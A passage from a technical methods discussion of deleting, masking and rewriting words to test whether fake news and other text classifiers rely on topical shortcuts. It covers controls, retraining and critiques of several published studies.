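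Topic models group words without using the labels. The best-known, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Deleting the top words of a "vaccines" topic would remove the theme from both classes, whether or not it predicted the label. But Kumar and colleagues warn that LDA topics miss some topical information and can include words that aren't topical. They trained two models on essays by learners of English. On essay questions absent from training, the model trained to ignore LDA topics reached 50.1% accuracy, while the model trained to ignore words with high log-odds scores reached 60.4%.

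Software can easily find named entities, but they don't include "measles" or "vaccine", so deleting them leaves much of the topic in the text. Deleting words from a hand-made list tests the clearest question because the researcher knows why each word is there, but it will miss any shortcut that nobody suspected.

### Deleting a word completely

The ranking should use only the training articles. If a researcher ranks words by their association with the labels in the test articles, some will rank highly by chance, and deleting them will lower the test score more than deleting equally useful words chosen from another sample.

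Deleting one form of a word may also achieve little. Kumar and colleagues' list for Finnish speakers includes "finland", "finnish", "finns" and "finn", so deleting K = 4 words could remove just one idea. Synonyms are harder to handle. "Jab" and "shot" can stand in for "vaccine", but deleting "shot" also affects reports of shootings. Researchers should therefore state whether K counts single words or groups of related ones.

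Many classifiers also count pairs or triples of adjacent words, and deleting words changes these. Removing "of" and "the" from "Secretary of the Treasury" eliminates the pair "Secretary of" and creates "Secretary Treasury". Dickinson notes that this can erase a real distinction, since without "and" and "or", two separate clauses of the US Constitution, Privileges and Immunities and Privileges or Immunities, look the same. Removing a word from the model's vocabulary instead, along with every pair that contains it, as Verma does, creates no new pairs.

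Transformers raise a different problem because they split many words into smaller pieces, called subwords. A model might split "Whitlock" into "whit" and "lock". Deleting the piece "lock" wherever it occurs would also damage "padlock". It is safer to delete whole words from the text before the model splits it.

Testing one value of K is rarely enough. Kumar and colleagues replaced the K words most strongly associated with each native language with a special token, then tested the unchanged classifier on posts from the same forums. Its accuracy was 52.5% with nothing masked, 32.8% with K = 20 and 28.5% with K = 200. A test at K = 200 alone would not have shown that most of the drop came from masking the first 20 words for each language.

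K is also a poor measure of how much text is removed. Stanford NLP's *Statistical properties of terms in information retrieval* reports that the 30 most common words make up 31% of the running text in a large Reuters collection, and the 150 most common make up 47%. Thirty politicians' names would make up far less. A deletion test should report the share of text removed as well as K, ideally for each class separately, since deleting a list of fake-class words will shorten the fake articles more.

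### Deleting, masking and rewriting

Deleting the name from "Whitlock ordered hospitals to hide deaths" leaves "ordered hospitals to hide deaths", which sounds like an instruction. Replacing the name with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, shows that something is missing. An entity type such as "PERSON" also shows that the missing word referred to a person, and a rewrite such as "A politician ordered hospitals to hide deaths" restores normal English.

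Mask tokens suit transformers like BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. The two best methods were replacing the words with mask tokens and leaving them in place but stopping the model from attending to them. On film reviews, cutting words out of RoBERTa's input gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than blocking attention to them. Part of the accuracy lost after a plain deletion can therefore come from the unfamiliar text that remains. A classifier can also learn from the masks themselves. If fake articles name more people, for example, masking names will leave those articles with more masks.

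Filling the gap left by a deleted word with a plausible one may put the same word back. If "vaccine" is deleted from "measles vaccine", BERT might well guess "vaccine". In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that replacing words with BERT's guesses measured their importance better than deleting them. With replacement, highly predictable words always scored as almost unimportant, however much the classifier relied on them.

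Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, compared deletion with two kinds of label on fake news. "Diachronic bias" is their term for errors that arise because a dataset reflects the time of its creation. They ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\ln\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)},$$

where $p(w,l)$ is the share of all phrase occurrences that are phrase $w$ in a text with label $l$. A phrase scores highly if it is both frequent and concentrated in one class. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, "barack obama" ranked second for the fake class. In posts about the coronavirus from 2020, "donald trump" and "bill gates" were near the top, and 98% and 100% of their occurrences were in fake posts.

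Murayama and colleagues then trained BERT on altered texts and tested it on texts altered in the same way. They deleted all named entities, replaced them with their types, or replaced only people's names with a role from the database Wikidata, so that Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 both became "President of the United States". The table gives accuracy in percent for three of their tests on different or later data:

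| Treatment of names | Headlines: 2012–2015 to 2016–2018 | Headlines to coronavirus posts | Celebrity news to coronavirus posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.9 | 53.0 | 58.3 |
| Deleted | 65.9 | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Replaced with entity type | 63.9 | 68.0 | 56.8 |
| People replaced with role | 66.4 | 68.9 | 72.4 |

Names clearly hurt BERT's performance when it was trained on old headlines and tested on coronavirus posts. On later headlines of the same kind, which better isolate the effect of time, removing names gained at most two or three points. How words were replaced could matter more than which words were chosen. When BERT was trained on celebrity news, deleting entities scored almost 20 points higher than replacing them with their types, but that training set had only 400 articles, so the figure may be unstable.

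Within the coronavirus dataset, deleting every entity lowered accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.9%. A retrained model could therefore do without the names that almost perfectly marked a post as fake, because it had plenty of other clues. Replacing names with roles keeps some of those clues, since "President of the United States" still marks a story as political. The roles can also be wrong, as when the software replaced "Modi" in "PM Modi" with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014.

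Rewriting whole sentences gives more control over what changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this approach. A language model proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts and writes each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate samples. Another language model then makes a small edit that removes the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks the meaning. If the edits lower the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than a set threshold, the system flags the pattern as one the classifier used. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

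On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though that pairing multiplied the odds of one label by about ten.

UNMASK found no shortcuts among 13 word patterns in film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the sentiment task measures words of praise or criticism. The design of the edits probably contributed too, since an edit that must keep a review positive can replace one word of praise with another and give the classifier the same information. The same would happen with topic. If changing "vaccine" to "jab" left a prediction unchanged, the classifier might still be relying on the subject of vaccination. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the biases their system cannot detect, and they did not test it on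 fake news. Removing the subject of the Whitlock story completely would also change what it claims, so the original label might no longer apply.

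## Deleting the words and measuring performance again

Once researchers have a ranked list of words, the rest of the test is mostly repetition:

1. Train the classifier on the full training articles and record its score on the full test articles.
2. Choose several values of K, such as 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200.
3. For each K, delete the top K words from the test articles and score the same classifier again. This is test-time deletion.
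4. For each K, delete the words from the training articles as well, train a new classifier and score it on the shortened test articles. This is retraining deletion.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control words that are as common as the target words.
6. Repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its chance elements.
7. Check whether another model can still predict each article's topic from the words that remain.
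8. Plot the drop against K for the target words and the control words together.

If $S(K)$ is the score with K words deleted, the drop at K is the score with all words minus that score:

$$D(K) = S(0) - S(K).$$

If F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the drop is 0.04. A negative drop means that the classifier did better without the words.

Deleting words only at test time tests the original model, but on unusual text. Deleting them from the training texts as well and retraining removes the mismatch between training and test texts, and measures how well the remaining words can predict the label. However, the retrained classifier is a different model from the original.

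### Two words that always occur together

A small example shows how far the two methods can disagree. Suppose half the articles in a corpus are fake. The words "measles" and "vaccine" always occur together, in 90% of the fake articles and 10% of the real ones, and no other word helps to predict the label. A logistic regression that gives the two words equal weights computes

$$z = -2.197 + 2.197\,x_{\text{measles}} + 2.197\,x_{\text{vaccine}},$$

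where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The number 2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9, or the log-odds of a 90% probability. An article with both words gets $z = 2.197$ and a 0.9 probability of being fake. An article with neither gets $z = -2.197$ and a probability of 0.1. Both probabilities match the corpus, and the model labels 90% of the articles correctly.

If "measles" is deleted, the two remaining terms cancel in the test articles about the disease, so $z = 0$ and the probability is 0.5. A new model trained without "measles" gives "vaccine" a weight of 4.394 and is as accurate as before.

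| Words deleted | Model | P(fake), articles on the topic | P(fake), other articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| "measles" | Original | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% to 90% |
| "measles" | Retrained | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Both | Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Both | Retrained | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The range in the second row comes from the tie at 0.5. Accuracy stays at 90% if the software labels every tied article fake, and falls to 50% if it labels them all real. ROC-AUC is 0.90 in both cases because articles on the topic still rank above the others. The average change in probability is therefore worth reporting as well as accuracy.

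The test-time result also depends on how training divided the weight between the two words. Any two weights that add up to 4.394 give the same predictions on full articles. If "measles" had all the weight, deleting it would cut accuracy to 50%, and deleting "vaccine" would change nothing. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favors an equal split, but other models may divide the weight unequally.

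Retraining, by contrast, can understate how much accuracy depends on the topic. Removing one word (K = 1) doesn't lower the retrained classifier's accuracy, but removing two (K = 2) lowers it by 40 points, so a researcher who stopped after one word would conclude that accuracy didn't depend on the topic.

### How much harm comes from the unusual text

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made the best-known measurement of this harm, using images, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a constant color. The accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the damaged ones. New networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. Of the 76 points that the original network lost, about 63 were due to the unfamiliar input and only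 13 to missing information.

Deleting a few dozen words is much milder than that. A bag-of-words model handles the deletion especially well, because every article already lacks most of the vocabulary and a deleted word is simply one more absent word. The main side effect is that the rescaling step in TF-IDF raises the values of the remaining words.

Transformers are more sensitive because they also use word order. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deleting function words with masking them when testing language models on grammar. Deletion generally lowered accuracy more, which suggests that the models used the positions of the words as well as their identity. But a mask can be just as unfamiliar to a classifier as a deletion. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* gives the example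 of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words and then shown only a mask token. Its sentiment training did not determine how it should classify that token.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the problem by masking words during fine-tuning, so the model is trained on the kind of masked text it is later tested on. One model can then handle every value of K without retraining, and a separate check confirms that each masked text still resembles the training data. This method suits researchers building a new classifier, but it is less useful for auditing an existing one because the extra fine-tuning changes the model being tested.

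### Unmasking, ROAR and ERASER

Researchers were removing words and retraining classifiers long before they studied fake news. In 2004 Moshe Koppel and Jonathan Schler introduced unmasking, a method for deciding whether the same person wrote two long texts. *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) illustrates it with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables*. Using the 250 most frequent words, a classifier could tell passages of the novel from the works of Herman Melville, James Fenimore Cooper or Hawthorne himself with more than 98% accuracy, so high accuracy could not rule Hawthorne out as the author. But only a few words distinguished the novel from Hawthorne's other work, such as "he", which was more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", more frequent in *Gables*.

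Unmasking uses this difference. It cuts both texts into chunks of at least 500 words and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of chunks apart. It then removes the three words with the largest positive weights and the three with the largest negative weights, trains again, and repeats. When one text was by Hawthorne, accuracy fell suddenly if the other was also by him and slowly if it was by Melville or Cooper. The speed of the decline matters because a fast one means that the texts differ in only a few words.

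Koppel and Schler's settings worked well on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors. A second classifier, trained on the curves, correctly classified 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs, or 95.7% overall. When Koppel and colleagues started from 1,000 words instead of 250, it correctly classified only 11 of the 20 same-author pairs. Ten rounds remove about 60 words, so most of a longer list remains. A deletion test has the same problem because a slow decline may only mean that K is small compared with the number of useful words.

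Potthast and colleagues were the first to apply unmasking to kinds of news instead of authors. They compared sets of 100 articles and averaged the accuracy curves over five runs. Accuracy fell faster when separating left-wing from right-wing hyperpartisan news than when separating either from mainstream news, which supports their view that the two extremes share a style. It also fell faster when separating fake from real news than when separating either from satire. The satire comparison is weaker evidence because the satire came from a different corpus, and any difference between the corpora would also have kept accuracy high.

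The averaging is necessary because single curves can be very noisy. In *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts*, Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to texts of about 4,000 words by drawing words at random to form the chunks. They needed about ten runs for stable results. They also recommend removing between 5 and 20 words per round, because removing too many makes the curve drop almost in a straight line, and little can be learned from its shape. Spacing the values of K too widely causes the same problem.

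Hooker and colleagues built remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, on their ImageNet finding. It tests an attribution method by replacing the pixels the method ranks highest, in both training and test images, and then training new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than when random pixels are replaced. Many popular methods did no better than random. The test takes a lot of computation because it requires many datasets and networks; Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

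They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, as in the measles example. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and proposed a partial remedy. In their example, a reviewer calls a film "great" and says they "really liked it". Masking "great" does little harm because "liked" remains. Madsen and colleagues therefore rank the words again after each round of masking and retraining, much as unmasking does. In the measles example, removing "measles" doubles the weight of "vaccine", which is then removed next. On a dataset of long, repetitive medical records about diabetes, only this recursive version showed that a common attribution method had found words that mattered.

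*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR consistently favors blurry importance maps and recommends using it more cautiously. That criticism concerns comparisons between attribution methods, so it applies less directly to a test with one fixed list of words.

The usual scores for test-time deletion come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for article $x$, and let $r$ be a selected set of words. Then

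$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. For an article about measles in the example, deleting one word gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and deleting both gives 0.8. Keeping only the two words gives a sufficiency of 0. Despite the name, 0 is the best possible result, and it means the rest of the article added nothing to the prediction. The forty-word check on Thibault and colleagues' datasets also kept only selected words, but it involved training a new model on them.

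DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in each text and average the results. On a version of FEVER that includes the evidence, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.212, against 0.034 for random words. These scores are based on probabilities, so they reflect a model's loss of confidence even when its answer stays the same.

### Controls for the damage that deletion does

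Removing any words shortens and distorts the text, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the deleted words were special. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written documents with library subject labels, includes a control for this. One version of the test removed the words that named a document's own labels, an average of about nine per document. A "sham" version removed the same number of random words from the same document. Removing the label words lowered macro F1 by about 3.4 points, while removing random words lowered it by almost nothing.

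Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, made a similar comparison on Reddit posts. They studied cases where a group of models corrected a mistake by one of its members. Removing the five words on which the models' attributions differed most undid 58% of these corrections, while removing random words undid 12%.

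Matching the number of words is only a partial control, because words picked at random from running text are largely function words, while the target words are mostly names and nouns. In a frequency-matched control, the researcher pairs each target word with a random word that is about as common. If "vaccine" appears in 800 training articles, its partner could come from the words that appear in 750 to 850. The researcher should draw many such lists, because some will include useful words by chance. With 19 control lists, a target list that was no different from them would still have a 1 in 20 chance of causing the largest drop in performance.

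A control list of equally frequent words isn't available when the target list is the K most frequent words, because every other word is rarer. The researcher can only approximate this control, either by removing the same number of randomly chosen words from each article, as *SHELF* does, or by removing a longer list of rarer words that makes up the same share of the text.

The target list should also be the same for every article. *SHELF* removes only the words of a document's own label, so "birds" disappears from documents about birds but can stay in others. A classifier trained on such texts could learn that any document containing "birds" belongs to another class. With one fixed list, the shortened text depends only on the original text, so deleting words can't add information about the label.

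The curve also needs a baseline, such as the score Madsen and colleagues report with 100% of the words masked. This score shows how much a model can still get right from unbalanced classes or, in tasks with two texts, from the unmasked text. For fake news, article length could also raise the baseline, because a fully masked article keeps its length and the fake articles in Horne and Adalı's samples were shorter than the real ones.

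#### Seeds and the noise floor

Training the same neural network twice can give slightly different scores. Hooker et al. and Madsen et al. both trained five models for each condition and averaged the scores. Logistic regression varies much less between runs, but its score still depends on which articles are in the training and test sets.

Dickinson measured this variation directly in the study of single-word deletions from Supreme Court opinions. The study used cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. Dickinson divided the opinions differently and measured more than a thousand of the deletions again. For the 300 most common of these words, the typical error in a word's effect on predicting ideological direction was about 0.00095 F1. The study therefore counted a word as useful to delete only if its effect exceeded a noise floor of 0.001145.

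The choice of test articles added far more uncertainty. Deleting all 78 words that passed the threshold raised F1 by 0.0023 on 766 opinions that were not used to choose the words, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0124 to +0.0170. Dickinson also deleted the words in three standard stop-word lists and retrained. F1 fell in all twelve tests, by 0.0013 to 0.0168, but every interval included zero. The twelve tests are also not independent, since they share many of the same words and opinions.

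Comparing a drop in accuracy with its standard error shows whether it is larger than expected by chance. Suppose deleting the words turns $b$ correct answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into correct ones among $n$ test articles. The drop is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With $n=1{,}000$, $b=60$ and $c=40$, the drop is 2 percentage points and the standard error is 1 point, so the evidence for a real drop is borderline.

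#### Is the topic really gone?

Deleting "vaccine" from the Eastmere story leaves "measles" and "hospitals", so a classifier could still recognize the subject. A researcher can check for this by training a separate model to predict the topic from the shortened articles. The topic labels should come from somewhere other than the word list, such as the newspaper's sections or human annotators. If the model predicts the topic well, the remaining words still reveal it.

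This check resembles amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method to test whether BERT uses grammatical information when it predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the lists of numbers that represent each word in BERT. They then removed the directions in those numbers that the classifier had used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words.

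Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. As a control, removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.65%, so most of the loss came from removing the part-of-speech information itself. Removing information about grammatical dependencies (which word depends on which) lowered accuracy to 7.05%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of that drop would have happened whatever the directions contained.

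The experiment also shows why being able to predict the topic from the text doesn't prove that a classifier uses the topic. A linear classifier could identify the starts of phrases with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's word prediction.

As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back as a separate input, retrained the later part of the model and checked whether performance returned. The equivalent for a fake news classifier is to delete the topical words, add a single topic label to each article and retrain. If the score recovers, losing the topic explains the drop. If it doesn't, the deleted words also carried other useful information. The control only works if deleting the words lowered the score.

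Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava also look at examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label it usually accompanies. For fake news, these would be real articles about vaccines. If the classifier calls them fake much more often than other real articles, it may be relying on the topic. In the measles example, it would misclassify all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava use this check only to decide which cues to test further, because the articles may share other features.

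### Both deletions on tribunal decisions

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, ran both kinds of deletion on the same classifier. It predicts whether a claim at the UK Employment Tribunal ended in a win, a loss or another outcome. Its input is a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model extracted from the written decision. Because judges write decisions after reaching an outcome, phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the outcome.

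The classifier used logistic regression or a similar linear model on the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek, to flag the phrases that revealed the outcome, and it chose 200, or 4%. They then compared four conditions on 1,128 claims that an expert had labeled:

| Condition | Training texts | Test texts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
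| Test-time deletion | All phrases | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Retraining deletion | Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |
| Leaked phrases only | Only the 200 | Only the 200 | 56.07 |

Deleting the phrases only at test time lowered the score by 1.42 points, while deleting them and retraining lowered it by 0.65, so the retrained model recovered more than half of the loss by using other phrases. A model given only the 200 phrases scored 56.07, compared with roughly 51 for legal experts who read the same summaries. As in the measles example, the deleted features could predict much of the outcome on their own, but the model performed nearly as well without them.

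Watson and colleagues conclude that their models use leaked phrases when they can but can still learn genuine legal signals without them. The small drop after retraining doesn't establish that the models learned legal signals, because other leaked wording may have remained. Removing "claimant failed to" from the features leaves overlapping phrases such as "failed to establish" unless DeepSeek flagged them too. DeepSeek's choices were also uncertain. On a sample of 30 phrases, it agreed with a law professor on 53% and with a doctoral candidate on 67%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 73%.

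Some of the flagged phrases may not have leaked the outcome. One of the strongest signs of a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim. A claimant would know the type of claim before the hearing, so this phrase is closer to a topical word than to a leaked outcome.

None of the interventions deleted random phrases for comparison, and the differences are small for a test set of 1,128 claims. If macro F1 changed by the same amount as accuracy, the test-time drop would be about 16 claims, and the gap between the two deletions would be about nine.

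## What a small or large drop shows

Very different classifiers can produce the same drop. Suppose F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.94 when a researcher deletes the 200 most common topical words and retrains. The classifier may never have relied on the topic, or it may have recovered the topic from the remaining words. A fall to 0.65 is no easier to interpret, because the classifier may have relied on the topic or the deleted words may have included the ones that stated the claims.

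### When the score barely moves

When the drop is small, the first explanation to consider is that other topical words carry the same information. In the example of "measles" and "vaccine", one spare word was enough to hide the topic's effect, and a real corpus may have hundreds of weaker ones. Suppose 101 words each occur in 60% of the fake articles and 40% of the real ones, independently of one another within each class. A classifier that uses one of these words gets 60% of the articles right. One that uses all 101, and labels an article fake if it contains more than half of them, gets about 98% right. Deleting ten of the words lowers that by only about half a point, and even with 25 words left the accuracy is still about 85%. A researcher who stopped at K = 10 would therefore see almost no change, even though none of the words bears on truth.

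Words in real news are not independent, so the votes would add up more slowly, but weak clues of this kind are common. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested every word in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, for a link with one of the three labels. The words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to "neutral" were "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words. For the 50 words most clearly linked to a label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the 50 least linked.

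A topic can also be detectable only from combinations of words. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once in each class, so any ranking by association with the label scores all four words at zero, even though the pairs determine the label. In a news corpus, "senator" and "vaccine" might each be uninformative alone but indicate a fake story when they occur together.

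Publisher style can also explain a small drop. Deleting "vaccine" from the Eastmere story leaves its dateline, photo credit and capitals in place. Verma attributes the small drops on the ISOT corpus to editorial style spread over many words. If Verma is right, the classifier should score lower on articles from publishers absent from its training data, even when the subjects are familiar.

The remaining explanation, that the model uses veracity cues, needs the most support because a small drop does not rule out the other two. The score would have to hold up on new subjects and new publishers, and the predictions would have to track whether the stories are true. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, such as the name of the town in the Eastmere story. A sensitivity test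 makes the smallest change that should flip the label. Raising the town's population from 240 to 240,000 removes the contradiction, so a classifier that relied on it should give the story a lower probability of being fake.

### When the score falls sharply

A model that relied on topic should show a large drop in score. Two of the controls described earlier can support that explanation. If it is right, deleting other equally common words should lower the score only slightly, and adding a single topic label to each shortened article should restore most of the score.

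But the deleted words may have been part of the claim. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare two kinds of word that researchers call spurious. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, and anyone can still judge the review without it. "Not" in the sentence "The differential will not grow" is different. It doesn't determine by itself whether the sentence contradicts another one, but nobody can answer without it. Joshi and colleagues measure this with the probability of necessity, which for a word $w$ in a text with label $y$ is

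$$\mathrm{PN}(w) = P(y_{w \to v} \neq y).$$

Here $y_{w \to v}$ is the label the text would have if $v$, a random word that fits the context, replaced $w$. A matching probability of sufficiency measures how often adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label $y$. The director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

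A topical word in a news story can be part of the claim, a shortcut for the classifier, or both. In "Whitlock hid deaths from the vaccine", replacing "vaccine" with "fire" could turn a false story into a true one, so the claim depends on the word. The word may also be a shortcut, if most stories about vaccines in the corpus are fake. Deleting it removes both the claim and the shortcut. Even a perfect fact-checker would do worse on the shortened text, so a large drop doesn't show that the model was relying on the shortcut. One way to check whether the deletion removed the claims is to see if fact-checkers can still reach the same verdicts on the shortened articles as on the full ones.

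Damage to the text is the easiest explanation to check, because random deletions and retraining already measure it.

| Drop | Explanation | Further result that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Other topical words carry the same information | The score falls at larger K, once a separate model can no longer predict the topic from the remaining words |
| Small | Publisher style remains | The score falls on publishers absent from training, even on familiar subjects |
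| Small | The model uses veracity cues | The score holds on new subjects and publishers, and predictions follow edits that change only whether the claim is true |
| Large | The model relied on topic | Equally common control words do little harm, and adding a topic label restores the score |
| Large | The deleted words carried the claim | Fact-checkers can no longer reach the original verdict, and adding a topic label does not restore the score |
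| Large | Deletion damaged the text | Random deletions do as much harm, and retraining recovers most of the loss |

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and the further tests also have problems. Joshi and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa predicts that a premise implies a hypothesis whenever the two share most of their words. On pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer, the model was right 56.2% of the time in HANS, a test set built for the purpose, and 93.6% of the time on similar pairs from MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so part of the difference may come from unfamiliar grammar. A fake news classifier that fails on new subjects may also do so for more than one reason.

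### Six models without their keywords

*Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection* (Alsaid, 2026) draws a strong conclusion from a small drop. The study used 500,000 tweets with the hashtag #Ukraine from March 2024 to March 2025. Alsaid trained six models to sort tweets into six kinds of "social noise": image curation, relationship management, conflict engagement, cultural agency, affiliation and politics, and norms and beliefs. Alsaid then deleted a list of keywords for these categories from the tweets and retrained every model, so this is a retraining deletion.

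Three of the models are neural networks: RoBERTa, a BiLSTM (which processes the words in order, in both directions) and a CNN (which looks for patterns in short runs of words). XGBoost, random forest and AdaBoost combine many decision trees. The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 16.67%. Before any words were deleted, LIME assigned weights to the 20 most influential words in each tweet, and the last column gives the keywords' share of that weight. All figures are percentages.

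| Model | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy without | Share of accuracy kept | Keywords' share of LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 97.17 | 88.69 | 91.3 | 16.9 |
| BiLSTM | 96.94 | 16.67 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| CNN | 96.69 | 87.06 | 90.0 | 22.4 |
| XGBoost | 95.61 | 86.25 | 90.2 | 10.4 |
| Random forest | 91.69 | 83.83 | 91.4 | 16.1 |
| AdaBoost | 79.94 | 68.64 | 85.9 | 10.2 |

Alsaid concludes that the four models that kept about 90% of their accuracy rely on broader context rather than on keywords alone, and that the BiLSTM depended heavily on the keywords. The LIME analysis seems to support this, since Alsaid reports that 89.6% of the predictive weight fell on "contextual" features. However, that figure matches only XGBoost's result. The average across the six models is about 85%, and the contextual share is far lower in some categories. Keywords received 60.4% of RoBERTa's weight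 for norms and beliefs, and 96.7% of the CNN's for conflict engagement.

The labels describe what a person is doing by posting, such as signaling loyalty or picking a fight, not whether the post is true. Alsaid says that a tweet containing only a slogan of support isn't misinformation. Even if the models had learned these categories perfectly, that would not show they could recognize a false claim.

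The deleted keywords had almost certainly also helped to assign the labels. Alsaid calls them "labeling keywords", describes a "keyword-enhanced classification framework" and mentions no human annotators. A related experiment adds a class for tweets that lack a clear keyword signature for any category. If the labels came from keywords, the 97% accuracy largely measures how well a model can recover a word list. After the deletion, the model has to predict which keyword was removed. "Church" and "priest" would be good clues that a tweet had contained "faith", and a model could use them without understanding the tweet.

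Some of the remaining clues may have been even more direct. Alsaid deleted whole words only, so deleting "attack" would leave "attacks" and "attacked" in the text. The study reports 102 labeling keywords, but its appendix lists about 60 for each category, and many of those may also have stayed in. In the LIME analysis, "contextual" means only that a word is not on the deleted list, so it would include "attacks".

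The random forest's result is the best evidence that correlated words were enough. It kept the largest share of its accuracy, 91.4%, using only TF-IDF values for single words and two- or three-word phrases. Alsaid also describes the six categories as highly separable by vocabulary. This doesn't prove that RoBERTa used the same clues, but its retained accuracy isn't evidence of contextual understanding, because a model without that understanding did about as well by the same measure.

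"About 90% kept" also understates the loss. RoBERTa's error rate quadrupled, from 2.83% to 11.31%. Alsaid reports no control test, so it is unclear how much of that increase deleting random words would have caused.

The BiLSTM's collapse probably has another cause. Its F1 without keywords was 0.0476, exactly what a model gets by giving every tweet the same label. With six equally sized classes, that label has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 2/7. The other five score zero, so the average is 2/42. The other models' results show that useful words remained in the tweets, and LIME had given the keywords slightly less weight in the BiLSTM than in RoBERTa. A failed training run would explain these results. Alsaid used one fixed random seed, so retraining the BiLSTM with several others would be an easy way to check.

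### Is topic fair evidence?

Suppose the further tests do show that a classifier relies on topic. Researchers still disagree about whether that is a fault.

False stories cluster on some subjects, at least in the corpora that researchers use. In Weibo21, a collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, 76.1% of posts about disasters are fake, compared with 27.4% of posts about finance (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023, *Dual-Teacher De-biasing Distillation Framework for Multi-domain Fake News Detection*). If the wording of a post in this corpus fits real and fake news equally well, the best estimate of the chance that it is fake is therefore 76% for a disaster post and 27% for a finance post. A classifier that ignored the subject would make more mistakes on this corpus.

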